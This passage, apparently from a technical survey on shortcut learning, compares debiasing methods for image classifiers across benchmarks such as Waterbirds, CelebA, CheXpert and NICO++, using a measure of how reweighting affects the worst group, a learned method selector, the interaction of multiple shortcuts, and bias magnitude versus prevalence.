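The paper does not state the base of the logarithm or whether $K$ is averaged over images. Suppose the logarithm is natural and $K$ is an average. If ERM gives the correct label of a waterbird on land a probability of 0.20, and the reweighted model gives it 0.75, then $K=\ln(0.75/0.20)=1.32$, the value for Waterbirds. A positive $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group. Probabilities of 0.40 for ERM and 0.25 for the reweighted model would give $K=\ln(0.25/0.40)=-0.47$, the value for NICO++. A negative $K$ means that reweighting makes the worst group harder to classify, so the labelled attribute is probably not the main difficulty.

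The next table compares $K$ with Yang and colleagues' measure of how much the attribute reveals about the label, which runs from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| Benchmark | Link between attribute and label | $K$ | Best method in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.11 | 2.39 | DFR, 87.8% |
| CheXpert | below 0.001 | 1.35 | CBLoss, 75.1% |
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 1.32 | LISA, 87.0% |
| Colored MNIST | – | 0.80 | LISA, 71.1% |
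| MetaShift | 0.13 | 0.18 | Resampling, 80.0% |
| NICO++ | 0.04 | −0.47 | Focal loss, 37.8% |

$K$ is meant to differ from the strength of the correlation, because it also depends on how easily the network can learn the attribute and the label. When Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds, $K$ fell, although the correlation was unchanged. When they added noise to the birds, it rose. Replacing the reweighted model with one trained by GroupDRO gave almost the same values of $K$.

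The CheXpert value is harder to interpret. The attributes, race and gender, carry almost no information about the label, so a shortcut based on them can hardly explain a $K$ of 1.35. But the classes are very unequal, and weighting by group size also balances them. $K$ therefore probably reflects class imbalance on CheXpert, where the best method was CBLoss, which gives rare classes more weight.

A negative $K$ is unsurprising for NICO++. Reweighting cannot help a group with no training images, and it puts very large weights on the few images in the smallest groups.

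### Choosing a method from the data

Bell and colleagues suggest computing $K$ for a new dataset, finding the valid benchmark with the nearest $K$, and using the method that did best on it. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as new. They compared it with using GroupDRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and resampling, which had the best average over the valid ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

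| New dataset | Nearest benchmark and its best method | Nearest | Resampling | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert, CBLoss | 87.4% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| CheXpert | Citybirds, reweighting | 74.0% | 74.2% | 71.8% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds, LISA | 88.5% | 88.2% | 89.5% |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds, LISA | 71.1% | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST, LISA | 72.3% | 80.0% | 75.9% |
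| NICO++ | MetaShift, resampling | 35.6% | 35.6% | 33.3% |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds, reweighting | 86.7% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++, focal loss | 59.3% | 58.8% | 58.7% |

Citybirds is a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from different regions of the world.

Bell and colleagues count the nearest benchmark as the best guide for five of the eight datasets. One of the five, NICO++, is a tie, and the margins on the other four are only 0.1 to 1.1 points. On MetaShift, the nearest-benchmark rule scored 7.7 points lower than resampling. Averaged over the eight datasets, resampling scored 72.3%, the nearest-benchmark rule 71.8% and GroupDRO 71.5%. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer the rule to plain resampling.

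Even when two datasets were nearly identical, results on one did not fully predict results on the other. LISA performed best on Waterbirds but scored 2.0 points lower than reweighting on Citybirds, although the two datasets have the same group sizes and $K$.

The rule also needs group labels for the new dataset, and errors in those labels distort $K$. Since $K$ depends on the network, Bell and colleagues could not compare image datasets with language datasets, and they had no suitable dataset to compare with CivilComments.

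*OOD-Chameleon* replaces the single number with a learned selector that needs no training runs on the new dataset. The selector takes as input the size of the training set, the number of input dimensions, the degree of spurious correlation, the imbalance of labels and attributes, and the availability of the spurious feature. It chooses among ERM, GroupDRO, oversampling small groups, undersampling large ones, and logit adjustment, which requires a larger margin of confidence for small groups.

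To train the selector, the researchers resampled labelled collections such as CelebA into many small datasets with different shifts and ran all five algorithms on each. They marked an algorithm as suitable if its worst-group error was within five points of the lowest. They report that using the selector's choices gave significantly lower error on unseen tasks than always using any one of the five algorithms. By the five-point standard, almost all the choices in Bell and colleagues' test would count as equally good, except on MetaShift.

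The researchers expect the selector to work only on shifts like those it was trained on. In most of their tests, it had labels for the spurious attribute. Its inputs describe only the training data, so they would be the same whether a PACS classifier was later used on pencil sketches or another new style.

### Removing one shortcut of several

A benchmark's group labels usually cover one shortcut, but its images may contain others. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* (Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the labels in standard benchmarks miss some spurious correlations. Two benchmarks can then rank methods differently because a method removes the labelled shortcut in both but strengthens the effect of an unlabelled shortcut in only one.

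*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) found that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another. It tested for this with UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a second object in the picture are misleading. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a theory of when this happens.

In Alavi's simplified model, each feature votes for a label. If a feature agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the training images, its vote has strength

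$$s=\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Suppose the car points to the right label in 90% of the training images, the background in 80% and the second object in 95%. Their votes are 2.20, 1.39 and 2.94. The classifier is right when the votes for the correct label outweigh the votes against it. The table shows the margin between the two for images where the car points to the right label, before and after training removes the background's vote.

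| Misleading features | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.53 | 5.14 |
| Background | 3.75 | 5.14 |
| Second object | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| Both | −2.13 | −0.75 |

Removing the background shortcut makes the classifier fail on pictures where only the second object is misleading. The classifier gives that object no more weight than before, but the background no longer helps offset it. The worst margin still improves, from −2.13 to −0.75. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as training removes more shortcuts, although individual groups can get worse. A benchmark that tests only misleading backgrounds would therefore show an improvement, while one that tests only misleading second objects would show a loss.

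In simulations with 19,200 combinations of shortcuts and groups, the predicted direction of change was right 99.4% of the time. The effect was weaker when training only partly removed a shortcut, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred when a shortcut such as the background was randomised in half of the training examples. Alavi also trained image networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added shortcuts (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating) and reports the same pattern.

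The theory assumes that shortcuts are independent of one another within each class, which is unlikely for the tubes and other signs of severe illness in chest X-rays. *MiMu* (2025), a paper on transformers, hypothesizes that combining a weak shortcut with a strong one may make a model rely less on the strong one. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that the usual tests check whether a model avoids known shortcuts, not whether it has learned features relevant to the task.

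### Stronger and more uniform biases than usual

Benchmarks may also favour certain methods because their biases are unusually strong and affect every image. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, separate these two properties. The magnitude of the bias for an attribute value $a$, such as a water background, is the distance between the overall mix of labels and the mix among images with that value:

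$$\rho_a=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y\mid a)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are the same. The prevalence of bias is the share of images whose value has a magnitude above some threshold.

In the Waterbirds training set, the magnitude is about 0.96 for water backgrounds and 0.43 for land. Every image has one of these backgrounds and both magnitudes exceed the threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence is 1. Kuang and colleagues report much lower prevalence in two datasets that nobody designed to be biased: 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and 0.15 for race and risk level in COMPAS, a set of criminal risk assessments.

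Two examples are a small sample, and prevalence depends on which attribute the researchers examine. CelebA, whose correlation was already in the photographs, falls in between. The same formula gives a magnitude of about 0.18 for men and 0.03 for women, so only the photographs of men count as biased and the prevalence is about 0.42.

Kuang and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect low prevalence. They prove that, with two labels and two attribute values, both values can be strongly biased only if the attribute and the label it goes with are about equally common and neither is rare. The absence of a rare attribute reveals very little about the label, even when its presence reveals a lot.

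Kuang and colleagues found that existing methods without bias labels failed at low prevalence, when few images contain the misleading feature. Like JTT, such methods usually rely on a biased first model to find the exceptions. At low prevalence, many of that model's mistakes are probably on images that are just difficult. They report that their modification, Debias in Destruction, improved existing methods at both high and low prevalence.

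Chest drains in CXR14 appear to be a strong bias with low prevalence. Only 2.7% of the images in the validation set described earlier are labelled as showing one. JTT therefore has far fewer informative images to learn from there than on Waterbirds, where every background is informative.
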